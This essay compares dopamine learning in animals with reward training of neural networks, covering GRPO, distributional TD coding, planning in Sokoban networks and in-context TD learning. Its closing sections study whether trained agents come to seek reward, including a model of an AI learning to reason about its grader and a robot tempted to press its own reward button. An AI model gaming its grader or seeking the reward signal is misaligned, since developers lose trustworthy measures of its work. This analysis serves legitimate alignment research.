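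The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made them short of sodium. The next time the salt lever appeared, the rats went up to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, much as they did with the sugar lever. They had not tasted salt since being given the drugs, so they had had no chance to learn that it now tasted good.

They had probably never felt a need for salt before either. As *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* explains, laboratory food contains so much sodium that the animals almost never run short. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* likewise notes that the rats in the experiment had no opportunity to relearn what salt was worth.

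A cached value cannot explain this. The rats had only had bad experiences with the lever, so its stored value should have been negative, and multiplying that value by a stronger motivation would only make it more negative. The lever must have triggered some information about the salt itself, and the salt's value then changed with the state of the rats' bodies.

In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield describe a theory of how bodies might assign such values. In this theory, the body has a set point for each thing it needs, such as water or energy, and reward is the amount by which an event brings the body closer to its set points. Suppose a squirt of salty water adds one unit of sodium. If the rat is at its set point, the squirt takes it one unit away, for a reward of −1. If the rat is three units short, the same squirt leaves it two units short, for a reward of +1. *Homeostatic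 Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies a model of this kind to salt.

On this theory, the reward signal depends on what the body already needs. Recordings in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* support this, since the response of dopamine neurons to the taste of salt depended on whether the rat was short of sodium. When the same researchers blocked dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, they found no effect on the rats' appetite for salt, although it did affect how much water they drank. Dopamine in that region therefore seems to reflect the rats' need for salt without being necessary for their appetite for it.

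It is less clear how far the result extends to other goals. Animals usually have to learn the value that guides lever pressing, as the work on incentive learning found. The salt-deprived rats did not have to press anything and only approached a cue, which is Pavlovian behaviour and, as Hershberger's chicks showed, need not serve a goal. Their sudden interest in the lever shows that a want can appear without reinforcement, but not that they would have chosen an action in order to get salt. Salt may also be a special case, since an animal that has to learn by trial and error how to correct a sodium shortage could die first.

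### What reinforcement contributes

Natural selection presumably produced the rat's appetite for salt. Like reinforcement, selection keeps what works, but it changes a population over generations rather than a single learner. A theory of dopamine learning therefore cannot explain where the appetite came from.

People also set themselves goals that are not innate, which Juechems and Summerfield describe as new set points for things like financial security or moral worth. Nobody has shown how people acquire these set points. Reinforcement could well be involved. For instance, a person might at first save money only to get food, and later come to value saving for its own sake.

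An animal's knowledge of consequences depends more on learning than its basic appetites do, but animals can acquire it without reward. Rats can learn a maze or a sequence of sounds before either is useful to them. Reinforcement most clearly helps animals turn this knowledge into behaviour, by strengthening the choices that have worked in each situation.

Reinforcement might also train an animal to decide when to consult what it knows and when to rely on habit, though none of these experiments tested this. It could then strengthen goal-directed control without supplying the knowledge or the goals. This is the most plausible remaining version of the second premise. It is difficult to test in animals, because every rat that reaches a laboratory has a brain shaped by evolution and has already spent weeks feeding, exploring and learning from the results.

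## How does training a network by reward differ from dopamine learning in a brain?

The argument from dopamine depends on the assumption that reinforcement learning trains artificial networks with a signal similar to the brain's. Some networks, including many that play Atari video games, learn from temporal-difference (TD) errors. Language models, the networks most people now have in mind, often learn from reward without TD errors.

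### How reward trains a language model

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text, a stage called pretraining. During reinforcement, which comes later, the model answers questions, such as maths problems, a grader scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

In one widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model answers the same question several times. The algorithm then gives each answer an *advantage*:

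advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the model answers a problem four times, and the grader scores the answers 1, 0, 0 and 1, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. The mean score is 0.5. Every score is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, using the formula in *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026).

| Answer | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage | Effect on the answer's tokens |
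|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 | More likely |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | Less likely |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | Less likely |
| 4 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 | More likely |

If only answer 1 had been right, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and the others' about −0.58, so a rare success counts for more than a common one. If all four had been right, every advantage would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the question.

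Older methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate value. According to *PVPO* (2025), the critic is typically as large as the model itself, so it takes a lot of computation. GRPO uses the group's mean score instead, so it needs no learned value function and computes no TD error. *SmartSnap* (2025) applies the same method to agents, scoring a whole sequence of actions at once. Researchers were still training models this way in October 2026, for example in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026).

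### One score for the whole answer

Dopamine learning differs from this kind of training in at least five ways:

| | Dopamine learning in a brain | GRPO in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Error signal | Reward plus the change in expected reward, from moment to moment | Score of a whole answer compared with the group's mean |
| What it changes | Mainly connections in the striatum | Potentially every weight |
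| What else learns | The cortex, by predicting events | The same network, by predicting text beforehand |
| Source of reward | The animal's own brain, partly according to bodily need | A grader chosen by the developers |
| Learning during use | Continues for life | Weights normally stay fixed |

Both error signals compare a reward with an expectation. GRPO is closer to the Rescorla-Wagner rule than to TD learning, because that rule treats a whole trial as a single event. But an animal following the rule would carry its predictions over from earlier trials, whereas GRPO calculates a new mean reward for each group of answers and then discards it.

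Suppose answer 1 contains a mistake in its third line and corrects it in the fifth. GRPO makes both lines more likely, because the answer as a whole was right. An accurate TD learner would get a negative prediction error at the mistake and a positive one at the correction. GRPO can still discourage the mistake over many questions, because answers containing it should fail more often, but it needs more answers than the TD learner would.

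This difference weakens the argument from dopamine, because findings about TD errors in animals may not apply to a learner without them. But it weakens the argument less than it seems to, because the TD error contains no information about which outcome an action produces and so was never a good explanation of animals' goals.

### Where the analogy has worked best

Networks that do use TD errors resemble the brain closely enough to have suggested a new experiment. A standard TD learner predicts only the average reward. If a cue is followed equally often by 0 or 10 drops of water, the learner comes to predict 5 drops, although that amount is never delivered.

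*Distributional* TD learning uses many predictors, which give different weights to positive and negative errors. Suppose one predictor counts positive errors three times as heavily as negative ones. Its prediction, V, settles where the two balance:

3 × (10 − V) = V, so V = 7.5

A predictor with the opposite weighting settles at 2.5. Together, many such predictors describe the possible rewards and how likely each is. This method greatly improved networks' performance on Atari games.

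In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020), Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues proposed that dopamine neurons work in a similar way. They analysed recordings from mice that received unpredictable amounts of water, between 0.1 and 20 microlitres. For each neuron, they found the amount that left its firing rate unchanged, which should be the amount it predicted. These amounts differed widely between neurons. If all the neurons had shared one prediction, the amounts should have differed only through noise. Neurons that responded relatively strongly to positive errors also predicted larger rewards, as the theory implies.

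In *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* (2020), Dabney and Kurth-Nelson report that the team also reconstructed the range of rewards from the neurons' firing rates, and that the result closely matched the rewards the mice had received. But the team used the theory to interpret the firing, so the link between a neuron's weighting and the amount of reward it was tuned to is probably better evidence for the theory.

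Two papers published together in *Nature* in 2025 extended the idea to the timing of rewards. A learner with one discount factor cannot distinguish a small reward soon from a large reward later. With a discount factor of 0.5 per second, one drop of water after one second is worth 0.5, and so are four drops after three seconds. With a discount factor of 0.9, the single drop is worth 0.9 and the four drops are worth 2.92. Dividing each reward's value at 0.9 by its value at 0.5 gives 1.8 for the single drop and 5.83 for the four drops. This ratio depends only on the delay, so a learner that uses both discount factors can work out the reward's timing and size.

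Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, found that dopamine neurons in mice discount future rewards at different rates. Neurons that discounted steeply in one task also tended to do so in another, so the rate seems to be a property of the cell. In the paper's simulated maze, where some choices needed foresight and others needed attention to the next reward, an agent chose correctly 83 per cent of the time with one discount factor and 94 per cent with two.

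Discounting also varies between brain regions. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that dopamine signals in rats discount future rewards more steeply in the dorsolateral striatum than in the ventral striatum. These differences may help explain why estimates of the discount factor in mice disagree.

The Champalimaud Foundation's *Many Possible Futures* (2025) describes the companion paper, by Margarida Sousa, Joe Paton and colleagues. Mice smelled odours that predicted rewards of different sizes or after different delays. Some neurons weighted immediate rewards more heavily than others did, and some were tuned to expect larger rewards. Together, the neurons encoded a map of when a reward might come and how large it might be. In simulations, an agent with such a map could favour quick rewards when hungry and wait for larger ones when full, without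 a model of the world.

This map allows more flexibility than a single cached value, but it covers only the time and amount of reward. An agent that had only this map would not know to avoid the one food that had made it ill. Distributional coding is the clearest success of the analogy between brains and networks, but it is evidence about the form of a learning signal, not about goals.

### What reward can change

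Dopamine acts most strongly on the striatum, as in the small circuit that Campbell and colleagues studied. Reward training can update any weight in a language model, including those that help it represent facts and predict consequences. Training everything with one reward signal can impair abilities such as perception, as in Byrnes's example of the camper whose fear of spiders would make him worse at seeing them. Many versions of GRPO limit this kind of damage by penalising the model for moving too far from a fixed reference model.

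The wide reach of the updates makes it more plausible that reward could build goal-directed control in a network. If the network has a process that predicts consequences and improves its scores, reward can strengthen that process directly. In a brain, if the dopamine signal mainly changes the striatum, the cortex would have to learn to predict consequences in some other way. This difference supports the conclusion of the argument from dopamine but not the analogy, because it makes the network a better candidate than the brain for goal-directed control built by reward.

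### What the learner already knows

Neither a brain nor a language model starts from scratch when it learns from reward. Like the cortex in Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' model of the brain, a language model learns by predicting. But its pretraining and reinforcement change the same weights, rather than separate parts of the network as in the brain model.

In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) show mathematically why an agent's initial policy matters. They define thinking as actions that earn no reward and leave the world unchanged, but lead the agent to act better afterwards. In their example, an agent is in a corridor of ten positions with a reward at the right-hand end. It has two "thought states" and can use a step to switch between them. Under its initial policy, it walks away from the reward in one state and towards it in the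 other.

After one round of policy improvement, the agent learns to switch to the better thought state and then walk right. After ten rounds, it walks right in both states without switching, because switching delays the reward. Hanna and Corrado prove that a round of improvement will add a thinking step only if the policy the agent would follow after thinking is already better than its current one. In this simplified setting, model-free learning selects useful thinking that the initial policy already makes possible. They also report that open-source language models meet the conditions their theory requires.

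This weakens the claim that reinforcement alone creates goal-directedness, but makes it more plausible that a trained language model will be goal-directed. Reinforcement in animals most clearly helps turn existing knowledge into behaviour, and a pretrained model already contains much knowledge about what leads to what.

### Where the reward comes from

When a network is trained on maths problems, a grader might compare its final answer with the correct one. An animal has no external grader, so its brain has to produce the reward signal. In Byrnes's theory, as described in an essay in the magazine Asterisk, a largely fixed "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, produces rewards that train a "learning subsystem", including the cortex and striatum. A reward for surviving or reproducing would come too late to teach a young animal anything. Animals therefore evolved rewards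 for things that tend to help them survive and reproduce, such as food, warmth, play and exploration.

Some of these rewards depend on what the animal has already learned. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond when a note comes closer to the remembered song or moves further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons that signal to different compartments of a learning centre in the brain. The details of Byrnes's theory are still largely untested, but these examples show that a brain's learning signals carry much more information than a single score for a finished answer.

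Of the five differences, this one most weakens the argument from dopamine. The rat's sudden interest in salt came from a bodily need that evolution had connected to its behaviour, and a grader that checks a network's sums gives the network no such need. A network could still acquire goals from its training text or from the way developers grade it, but there is no reason to expect these goals to resemble an animal's just because both learned from reward.

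### Learning while the weights stay fixed

An animal keeps learning throughout its life, so a single bad meal can change what it works for. A language model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use, but it can still adjust its behaviour using information in the current conversation, which researchers call in-context learning. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' simulated network similarly switched sides after all its connections had been frozen. Fixed weights are therefore weak evidence that a network cannot pursue goals, although anything it learns only in context is normally lost when the conversation ends.

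In-context learning can resemble TD learning. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B a simple two-step task described in words (*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, 2025). The model chose left or right, saw an apple or an orange, then chose again and received points. It often found the best sequence of choices within 30 rounds, while a version with 8 billion parameters did no better than chance. Q-learning, a form of TD learning that stores a value for each action, described the larger model's choices better than a rule that considered only immediate points.

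The researchers then looked for TD errors inside Llama using sparse autoencoders, small networks that separate a model's internal activity into simpler features. One feature correlated at 0.58 with the TD errors of the Q-learning model. When they set this feature to zero, Llama earned fewer points and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Removing a feature unrelated to the TD error did not make its choices less like Q-learning.

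In another task, Llama predicted the moves of a Q-learning agent on a five-by-five grid. Setting four TD-like features to zero made its predictions much worse, while removing control features made little difference.

TD-like errors also appeared without any reward. Demircan and colleagues showed Llama a sequence of words from a random walk through a network of words. Some of the model's internal features resembled the successor representation, a table of expected future visits. Removing the feature most closely related to the errors that train this table reduced Llama's accuracy in predicting the next word from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent. Each word could lead to at least four others, so 24.3 per cent was close to the best possible accuracy.

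Nobody had built a TD rule into Llama, which, as Demircan and colleagues point out, had only learned to predict text. They used one language model, with separate autoencoders for each task, and did not find the circuit that computes the errors. Studies of other networks also suggest that TD learning is only one possible mechanism. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2025) found that transformers, the type of network used in language models, can acquire TD methods. But in *From Memories to Maps*, Fang (2025) trained a transformer on navigation-like tasks inspired by rodents, and it learned a strategy that was neither standard model-free learning nor model-based planning. The transformer stored intermediate results in memory and used them when it had to choose.

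Similar signals exist in models trained by reward. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) estimated a model's chance of reaching the right answer by letting it finish the same partial solution many times. They identified "value neurons", whose activity predicts this chance, and "dopamine neurons", whose activity predicts how much the chance changes from one paragraph to the next. One dopamine neuron's activity peaked when the model found a crucial step and dipped when it made a logical error.

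When Xu and colleagues set 1 per cent of the neurons in a single layer to zero, choosing them for their role in predicting value, one model's accuracy on maths problems fell from 75.2 per cent to between 1.2 and 37 per cent, depending on the layer. Removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because some of the chosen neurons may have unusually large activity and matter for other reasons. The name "dopamine neurons" also implies more than they found, because dopamine in a brain changes the connections that guide later behaviour, and nobody has shown that these artificial neurons do anything similar during training.

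Llama has a TD-like feature even though TD learning did not build the model, so finding such a feature does not show how a system was trained. For the same reason, recordings of dopamine neurons cannot show on their own that the brain learns by TD. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which changing the dopamine signal affected what animals had learned when they were tested a day later. Changing the signal in Llama altered only how the model handled its current task.

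## Can training by reward alone produce planning?

Knowing how a network was trained is not enough to tell what it computes. "Model-free" describes only the algorithm that adjusts the weights. The trained network may still contain a model of what leads to what, if having one brings in more reward. A network trained by a model-free method could therefore be a planner, a set of triggered responses or something in between, and researchers have to test it or look inside it to find out which.

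### A learning method that a network learned

In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent networks on long series of related problems. At each step, the network received its last action and the resulting reward as inputs. A model-free algorithm used the same reward to adjust the weights. The researchers then froze the weights and gave the network new problems of the same kind.

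In one problem, the network had five pulls on a set of eleven levers. One of the first ten levers gave 5 points and the other nine gave 1 point each. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1 point, and the amount indicated which lever gave 5 points (0.2 points meant lever 2, for example). Trying the ordinary levers one by one until the 5-point lever turns up, then staying with it, scores 11 points on average. Pulling the eleventh lever first gives only 0.55 points on average, but the network can then pull the 5-point lever four times, for an average total of 20.55. The network learned to pull the eleventh lever first, giving up some immediate reward to gain information.

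Since the weights no longer changed, the network must have learned about each new problem through changes in its activity. When the researchers stopped giving the network information about its rewards, it did no better than chance on the simpler lever problems. One learning method had in effect produced another that worked differently.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) turned this into a theory of the brain in which the prefrontal cortex and connected areas form a recurrent network. In their theory, dopamine slowly adjusts the network's connections over many tasks, and the network's activity handles the fast learning within each task. In one simulation, the training algorithm had a learning rate of 0.00005, while the trained network adjusted its choices at rates thousands of times higher.

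They also gave their network the two-step task, in which a planner tends to switch choices after reaching a reward by the rare route. The network chose as a planner would, although a model-free algorithm had trained it. Its reward prediction errors also looked model-based. In one trained network, a model-based learner's predictions accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in these errors, while a model-free learner's predictions accounted for almost none.

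If brains work this way, dopamine could build model-based control without carrying any information about particular outcomes. The second premise of the argument from dopamine, that dopamine learning made animals goal-directed, could then still be true. The theory predicts that disrupting brief dopamine signals during initial training would interfere with the development of model-based control. In Blanco-Pozo and colleagues' competing model, the cortex learns by predicting events, and reward trains only the basal ganglia. Both models produce choices that look model-based, so we cannot tell from an expert animal's choices which signal trained its cortex.

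### A planner or a good rule?

The two-step result is also weaker evidence of planning than it looks, because the simpler strategies that Akam and colleagues simulated can produce the same choices. One uses the last trial as a cue for the next choice. The other keeps a running estimate of which pair is better and has a fixed response to each estimate.

Training by reward could easily find these strategies. Planning has no advantage in the original task, so Akam and colleagues simplified the task and made the difference between good and bad choices larger. In the new version, the planner won on 64.9 per cent of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4 per cent. The two simpler strategies that imitate planning also beat the model-free learner, so the new task made them worth learning too.

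Wang and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2016 and tested for it in their 2018 work. The strategy that uses the last trial as a cue earned less reward than the network and matched its choices poorly. The strategy with a running estimate matched the network's choices about as well as planning did, so the two-step task could not show which of these two the network was using.

The team therefore built a harder test. A network moved among 32 locations, with two possible moves from each. The layout stayed the same, but the rewards were rearranged in every episode. One location earned the network 5 points, ten earned it 1 point and the other 21 lost it a point. The network received the list of rewards, waited for five steps and then made five moves. More than a billion lists were possible, far more than the network was trained on, so it could not have memorised the answers.

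On new lists, the network did nearly as well as possible. It beat a program that always took the shortest path to the 5 points, and another that used the successor representation, the stored table of expected visits that can pass a devaluation test without planning. The network's estimate of its future reward also became more accurate during the five-step wait, as expected if it was using the time to work something out. This is good evidence of planning, but it doesn't show how the network did it.

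### Reading a plan from a network's activity

Researchers have come closest to answering that question with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The usual research version has four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player cannot pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level unsolvable. Someone who thinks only one move ahead can make this kind of mistake long before noticing it.

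In 2019, Arthur Guez and others introduced a network that plays Sokoban well without a built-in model of the game or a search procedure. Its memory has three layers, each laid out like the board, and the network updates each layer three times before every move. It rivals MuZero, a program designed to learn a model and search ahead. But such good play might instead come from a large collection of clever rules.

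*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined a network of this kind after 250 million steps of training. Earlier definitions of planning would have ruled out this network because they required an explicit world model. Bush and colleagues instead say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. The agent can make these predictions by any method.

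To look for plans, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict one fact from a network's activity. For each square, one kind of probe predicted whether and from which direction the player would next step onto it. Another kind predicted whether and in which direction the player would next push a box off it. They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, so it was unlikely to be solving the puzzle itself.

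Control probes that made the same predictions from the board alone, without the network's activity, did far worse. The scoring gave equal weight to each of the five possible answers (up, down, left, right and never), so a probe could not score well by answering "never" for every square. The probes that read the network's activity for a square hardly improved when they could also read the activity for neighbouring squares, which suggests that the network stores the plan for each square at that square's place in its memory.

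Bush and colleagues combined the answers for all the squares to draw the route the network had planned for each box and watch it change. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have blocked the player's path to another box and its target. After a few more updates, it had switched to a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels, the network planned to push two boxes to the same target and then sent one of them elsewhere. When the researchers added a wall during a game, the network found a way around it.

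The plans also improved with time. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five moves, which gave the network 15 extra updates, the plans became better predictions of what the player later did. The examples of revision are less conclusive, because the researchers picked them from levels they had designed to make plans easy to see. Bad routes disappear in these examples, and the researchers infer from this that the network evaluates its plans.

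### Editing the plan

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues tested whether the plans affect behaviour by editing them. They made 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path, and another 200 in which one box could take a short or a long route. Each set consisted of 25 designs in eight orientations. Without editing, the network chose the short way.

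The researchers then edited the network's activity with the patterns the probes had learned to recognise. They added the pattern for "never" to squares along the short way and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long way. They counted an edit as successful only if the network solved the level by going the long way. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar strength.

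| Layer edited | Player's path: probe patterns | Player's path: random patterns | Box's route: probe patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random patterns varied widely. For the player's path, their standard deviations were more than 30 percentage points, so some random patterns must have worked quite often. The patterns from the probes worked much more reliably, especially for the player's path. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the edits changed the rest of the plan as well as the moves, apparently because the network planned a new route from the edited squares.

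Plans and their benefits also appeared together during training. The researchers tested a copy of the network after every million steps of the first 50 million training steps. The more accurately they could read a copy's plans with the probes, the more extra levels that copy solved when it had five moves to think.

### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a similar network, which had trained for 2 billion steps on 900,000 levels. Its memory consists of 96 channels, each with one number for every square of the board. In 59 of these, which the researchers call path channels, a high number on a square means that the player or a box will move from there in a certain direction. The network builds a route for a box like this:

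1. When the network sees a box or a target, it marks possible moves on the squares around it.
2. Its weights extend these marks one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two ends meet. The weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route usually turns only when something is in the way.
3. A wall produces negative numbers, which spread back along the route and erase it, so that another route can grow.
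4. If a box has two possible routes, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

The weights used in the second step contain information about where a box ends up after a push in each direction. Together with the negative numbers at walls, they form part of a model of how the game works, although the training algorithm had no such model.

To test whether the path channels hold the plan, the researchers erased what those channels had carried over from earlier moves, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced the share by only 10.5 per cent. The number of channels cannot explain this difference, because doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced the share by 41.3 per cent.

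The researchers also used their knowledge of the mechanism to extend the network's abilities. When they multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards (including the outer walls). They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately.

The network usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route's two ends meet first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it choose the longer one. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1 points, so a planner that compared routes by their reward would give longer ones a lower value, but the network's path channels do not record length. The part of the network that selects a route therefore does not calculate the reward that trained it. The researchers consider the network an example of a mesa-optimiser, a learned system that pursues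 a goal through its own internal reasoning.

### When it pays to stop and think

Extra time can help the network because it needs several updates to build a route. Taufeeque and colleagues cite an earlier result in which a network of this type solved 4.7 per cent more levels after being shown the opening position ten times. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the network sometimes moves in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to plan. Its plans, which predict its actions about 50 steps ahead, get longer and better during the first few steps.

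Training encourages pacing, even though it seems to waste moves. Solving a level earns 10 points, while pacing for five moves loses 0.5. If we ignore discounting and the smaller rewards for individual boxes, those five moves are worthwhile whenever they raise the chance of solving the level by more than 5 percentage points.

Pacing resembles what Hanna and Corrado call thinking, an unrewarded step that leads to better actions later. Their condition for choosing such a step can be written as:

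γ × (value after thinking) > value of the best ordinary action

Suppose thinking puts the learner in a state of mind from which its current policy is worth 0.8, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Thinking is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the best ordinary action is worth 0.3, the learner will start to think. If it later learns to act just as well without thinking, the ordinary action will be worth 0.8 and the learner will stop thinking. Hanna and Corrado prove that the best possible policy in their setting never thinks. Thinking is useful while a learner has a skill but does not yet use it in the right situations.

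In one demonstration, researchers used a small transformer as the agent on a five-by-five grid. It could move or output the letters A, B or C, which did not affect the grid. The researchers first trained it to imitate a player that output A before walking to the lower right corner and B before walking to the upper left. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left, a combination it had never practised.

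The pretrained agent quickly learned to output A, walk to the first corner, output B and walk to the second. When the researchers blocked the letters, a pretrained agent still learned the task, but much more slowly, because it had to discover that a few moves in one direction could trigger the same skills. Agents without pretraining never learned the task, with or without the letters, presumably because they almost never reached the reward by chance.

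### From thinking to reasoning language models

Hanna and Corrado view pretrained language models similarly. DeepSeek-R1, for example, learned to reason at length through reinforcement that rewarded correct final answers. The text it writes while thinking is not part of the answer, so it earns reward only by leading to a better answer. On their theory, reinforcement will encourage such text if the model already answers better after producing it.

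Researchers tested this condition by giving 11 open-source models sums of five four-digit numbers. When the models had to answer immediately, none got more than 7.2 per cent right. Every model did better when the question included the running totals. The weakest then got 28.5 per cent right, and one model with 7 billion parameters went from 5.1 to 96.1 per cent. But because the researchers supplied the totals, the models had only the last addition to do. The experiment shows that the models could use good intermediate steps, but it doesn't show whether they would have produced those steps themselves.

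A reasoning language model is not a case of planning from reward alone, because it also relies on what it learned in pretraining. Thinking, in Hanna and Corrado's sense, also doesn't have to involve planning. When the grid agent output A, it triggered a skill without predicting where that skill would lead. A language model that writes out several options and compares their likely results comes much closer to Bush and colleagues' definition of planning, but Hanna and Corrado's theory does not distinguish this from what the grid agent does.

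### How far the Sokoban results reach

The Sokoban networks are a purer test, because they learned by playing for reward rather than by imitating text. Their training also resembles the standard account of dopamine more closely than GRPO does, because they learned partly from errors in predicting reward. Such an error contains no information about where a box will go, but the networks could get that information from the boards they saw, and training favoured weights that used it. A learning signal that contains no information about outcomes can therefore help build a system that predicts them. The brain may differ, since dopamine acts mainly on the striatum.

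Several features of these experiments favoured planning. Short-sighted moves in Sokoban can lead to failure, and the hundreds of thousands of levels were too many for the networks to memorise solutions. A memory laid out like the board makes it easy to extend a route from one square to the next, and repeated updates give the network time to do so. Some of these features may be unnecessary. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a network without recurrent memory, and preliminary evidence in a simple version of Pac-Man. They say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

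These cases cannot show how often reward training produces planners, because researchers chose a game known to require planning and a network that already seemed to plan. The experiments also do not show that a planner can change its goals. Bush and colleagues changed the network's routes, but filling the targets always earned points. They did not test whether the network would leave the boxes alone if filling the targets stopped earning points, as a rat stops working for food that has made it ill. The network with 32 locations did adjust to new rewards, but it received a list of them in every episode and had always been rewarded in training for using that list.

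The Sokoban network even made plans in levels with no player, where no route could earn a reward. It seems to start planning whenever it sees boxes and targets, whether or not a reward is possible, and in that respect its planning resembles a habit.

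## What do reward-trained networks come to pursue?

To find out what a trained network pursues, researchers have to test it in situations where its possible goals don't occur together. A network trained to play Sokoban, for example, might pursue filled targets, the reward for filling them or something else that usually accompanies both, and its play in training cannot show which.

### Why a learner need not want reward

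In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is not "the optimization target" of agents trained by reinforcement learning, meaning that they generally won't try to get it. He had in mind model-free methods that adjust a policy directly, a family that includes GRPO. When an attempt earns reward, these methods strengthen the computations that produced the attempt, making them more likely to recur in similar situations.

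Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is processing rubbish, bins and the position of its gripper, so the reward strengthens computations about those things. If the robot later learns that the button changes its weights, it will never have been rewarded for planning to press it. If by then it cares about clearing up rubbish, it even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would make the robot more inclined to press the button and less inclined to clear up.

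Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but those agents need not want reward. Turner draws a comparison with evolution, which selected for passing on genes but did not produce animals that care mainly about passing on genes. Selecting for one thing also selects for whatever reliably accompanies it. If the bin is the only red object in the room, training favours robots that head for red objects just as strongly as robots that want reward.

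Some mathematical proofs guarantee that a reinforcement learner will find the policy with the most reward if it keeps trying every action, but no learner in the real world could survive doing that. Reward reinforces only what the learner has tried, so people who have never taken cocaine do not crave it, however strongly it would affect their brains.

Turner's essay also offers a test. An agent pursues reward if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can have only one.

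### Why a capable learner might

Turner's mechanism could also produce the opposite result. If an agent sometimes considers what will earn reward, and doing so raises its score, reward will strengthen that habit of thought as it would any other useful computation. Turner at first saw no particular reason for an untrained agent to think about reward, but in 2025 acknowledged having overlooked language models, which can acquire such thoughts in pretraining.

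The forum post *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to work out when such thoughts would spread. It compares an AI model's attempts at a task with and without reasoning about reward. Suppose the AI model reasons about its grader in 1 per cent of attempts, and those attempts succeed 80 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the rest. If each round of training multiplies the odds of such reasoning by the ratio of the two success rates, the odds double every round. After seven rounds, the AI model reasons about the grader in more than half of its attempts. But if after three rounds it succeeds just as often without such reasoning, the share stops growing at about 7.5 per cent.

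The post predicts that training on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely, as long as reward-seeking carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. Skill at one kind of puzzle may be little use for another, whereas working out what the grader rewards could help with both. That condition may not hold. One commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Another argued that if reasoning about the grader helps only an agent that already has the relevant skill, training might improve that skill rather than encourage reward-seeking.

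The answer changes somewhat if programmers build a planner into the agent. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes considers an agent with a model of the world, a learned value function and a procedure for choosing plans with high value. It makes plans to get whatever its value function rates highly, and this function can only learn from rewards the agent has already received. The reward signal is one of the things the function might come to rate highly, but only if the agent has a concept of that signal.

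Byrnes expects desires for other things to form before a desire for the reward signal itself can. A child learns early that sweets predict reward. Once that prediction is accurate, there is no prediction error left to learn from, so a child who later learns that certain brain signals predict the same reward does not start to crave the signals. This is Kamin's blocking effect applied to desires. Credit also tends to go to whatever came just before an unexpected reward, so the reward signal itself is unlikely to receive it. Byrnes concludes that a planner of this kind might want reward a little, as most people want to feel good, while caring about other things too.

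### Rats that press for a brain signal

Animals can apparently learn to want the reward signal itself. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats pressed a lever, sometimes hundreds of times an hour, to receive brief electrical stimulation of certain brain areas. But electricity excites many kinds of neuron, and *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage* argues that rewarding brain stimulation need not act through dopamine neurons.

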